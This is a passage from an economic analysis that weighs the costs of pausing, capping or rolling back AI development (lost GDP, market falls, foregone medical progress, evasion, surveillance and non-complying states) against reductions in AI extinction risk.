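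Stopping the boom would hurt while the economy adjusted. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centre construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the effect to 0.6%. If both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Capital Economics, a consultancy, also expects a retreat in AI investment to slow the economy without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up. The consultancy thinks countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer more.

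The fall in share prices in November 2026, which wiped out about $3 trillion, gives some idea of what a ban might do to markets. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that people spend 2.7 cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose, which implies $81 billion less spending, or 0.3% of GDP. A ban could easily cause a larger fall. If shares lost $15 trillion, spending would drop by $405 billion, or 1.4% of GDP, and a recession would be much more likely. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey in which economists named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession.

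Adding the whole fall in share prices to the other costs would count some losses twice. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price already includes the value of the company's data centres and of the growth investors expect from them. Some of the loss may also happen without a ban. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

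Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, forgo useful AI abilities, give up the American lead in AI, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They don't put a price on any of these. The inspections would be cheap. According to the interview summary, the equipment to verify what chips are doing would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. For a one-gigawatt campus, which costs about $41 billion, that is between $41 million and $410 million.

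### The case that a halt would cost far more

Wolfers's argument about zeros can also count against a halt. If advanced AI could be worth quadrillions of dollars, giving it up could cost quadrillions too. *One Quadrillion Dollars* (Wolfers and Vanek Smith, 2026) considers a case in which AI permanently raises American productivity by 50%, adding $15 trillion a year to the country's output. Valued like a bond that pays 5% interest, this extra income would be worth $15 trillion ÷ 5% = $300 trillion, and the worldwide total would be about a quadrillion dollars.

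Losing $300 trillion forever would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least about 9 percentage points (300/3,400). A temporary halt would lose less. If the 50% gain would have arrived evenly over 20 years, and a halt delayed all of it until afterwards, the break-even reduction would be 2.1 points. This assumes that as people get richer, extra income is worth less to them.

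Lost medical progress could matter even more. If better AI would have prevented nearly all deaths over 20 years, as Bostrom thinks possible, a 20-year halt would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 15 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the required reduction would be 1.5 points.

| What people lose through a 20-year halt | Break-even risk reduction |
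|---|---|
| Two years of AI investment, $1.2 trillion | 0.04 points |
| 5% of GDP for two years, in a severe recession | 0.06 |
| 2% of consumption every year | 0.2 |
| One percentage point of growth every year | 1.0 |
| Medicine that would prevent a tenth of deaths | 1.5 |
| A 50% rise in productivity over the 20 years | 2.1 |
| Medicine that would prevent nearly all deaths | 15 |

The lost investment and the recession are small compared with the lost growth and medical advances. If a halt meant giving up both the 50% productivity gain and the prevention of a tenth of the deaths, it would have to reduce the risk by 3.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a narrow limit like this removes 80% of the risk, the total risk would have to be above 4.5%. That is close to the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers. Someone who expects large benefits from AI can therefore reasonably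 oppose a 20-year halt and still think the danger is real.

The loss would be smaller than the last rows suggest, for several reasons. Existing models would remain, and Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its present abilities would change the economy as much as the internet did over 20 years. A halt would lose only what better models could add to that. Most of the medical gain depends on superintelligence turning out well, which is in dispute, and exemptions for medical AI would keep some of that gain. Bostrom writes that his calculation for people now alive does not reflect the view he would endorse all things considered.

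A shorter halt would also cost less. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. If consumption were 2% lower throughout the halt, five years would cost a quarter as much as twenty, and the break-even reduction in risk would be about 0.06 points.

None of this strengthens the case for a rollback, which would give up the same future growth and medicine as a halt, and ordinary computing too. Higher estimates of AI's potential benefits are a reason to prefer milder limits, or to spend more on safety without a halt. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Furman puts the whole American AI buildout at $840 billion a year. A 10% tax on it would raise $84 billion if companies did not cut back, nearly as much as the $100 billion that Jones calls easy to justify.

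### Evasion

All these thresholds assume that people obey the rules. The cost of a rollback depends on what most people do, but a single violator might eliminate its benefit. If half of all offices secretly kept their computers, a rollback might cost half as much, but it might prevent nothing if one of the violators used a hidden cluster to build a dangerous model.

Narrow limits are easier to enforce than a rollback because most of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres. These hold about 99% of it, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, and governments could require their owners to declare them. He expects projects using smuggled chips to fall behind the legal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of If Anyone Builds It that better verification would make a ban less restrictive, because inspectors could allow more uses of AI chips if they could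 distinguish safe uses from dangerous ones.

Narrow limits could also partly fail and still be worth their cost. If evasion cut the risk they remove from 8 points to 4, that would still be far more than the 0.2 points needed to justify a cost of 2%. A rollback has no such margin. It would also give almost every business a reason to cheat, since a firm with a hidden computer could undercut competitors that had gone back to paper. Few businesses would gain much by breaking a rule against training frontier models.

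### Surveillance and concentrated power

Level 3 might require searches of private homes, whereas inspecting a few thousand data centres does not. At $100 per inspection, visiting each of America's roughly 130 million households once a year would cost $13 billion, or only 0.04% of GDP. The loss of privacy would matter more. If the average American would pay 1% of consumption, or $560 a year, to avoid those visits, the risk that level 3 must remove would rise by 0.1 points, which is half the upper end of its range.

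Scher and colleagues admit that central control of AI chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers could also help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because the few people, perhaps one to ten, who control the first obedient superintelligence could hold unmatched power. They suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and openness about how inspectors work.

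Both effects should be counted in a policy's benefit, since a permanent dictatorship would itself be a catastrophe. Suppose enforcing a policy creates a 1% chance of such a dictatorship, and people consider that outcome half as bad as extinction. The policy's benefit then falls by 0.5 points. Narrow limits that removed 8 points would still remove the equivalent of 7.5, and might recover some of the lost 0.5 by preventing a dictatorship based on AI. A rollback would lose half of the one point it adds, and the chance of abuse would probably be higher, because the state would decide who could own a computer.

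### States that refuse

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country caught up. In either case, the countries that paused would bear the losses from pausing while the danger continued elsewhere.

If the risk is 10%, a six-month pause still gives each American a 10% chance of an extra half-year of life, worth 10% × 0.5 × $250,000 = $12,500. At 2% of consumption, the pause would cost that person only $560. But the $12,500 benefit is equivalent to lowering extinction risk by only an eighth of a percentage point. If losing the lead to a less careful developer raised the eventual risk by more than that, the pause would do more harm than good.

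A country that rolled back its computing while others did not would give up 40% of its income and weaken its army, and it would still be exposed to whatever other countries built. If every other country complied, it would have a strong incentive to refuse, because keeping its computers would make it 67% richer than a similar country that gave them up (1/0.6 = 1.67). More states would therefore need to be forced into a rollback than into a cap on AI training.

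Enforcing limits by force also carries risks. The MIRI draft begins with export controls and sanctions and allows members to go further to disrupt a dangerous project. If that created a 1% chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity, it would offset 0.1 percentage points of the policy's benefit. The benefit of narrow limits could easily exceed this loss. A rollback would probably need more coercion, and each additional conflict would reduce the small benefit that a rollback adds to narrow limits.

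One argument for going beyond a cap is that it would give governments more time to respond if a country broke the treaty. Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI chips in place, and they acknowledge that a country which broke the treaty could then move quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain behind them, that country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. This supports a strict version of level 2, which would have to remove only about 0.3 points of risk to justify even the top of its cost range, although dismantling factories that also make ordinary chips would cost more. Taking computers out of hospitals and ports as well would add little to the delay.
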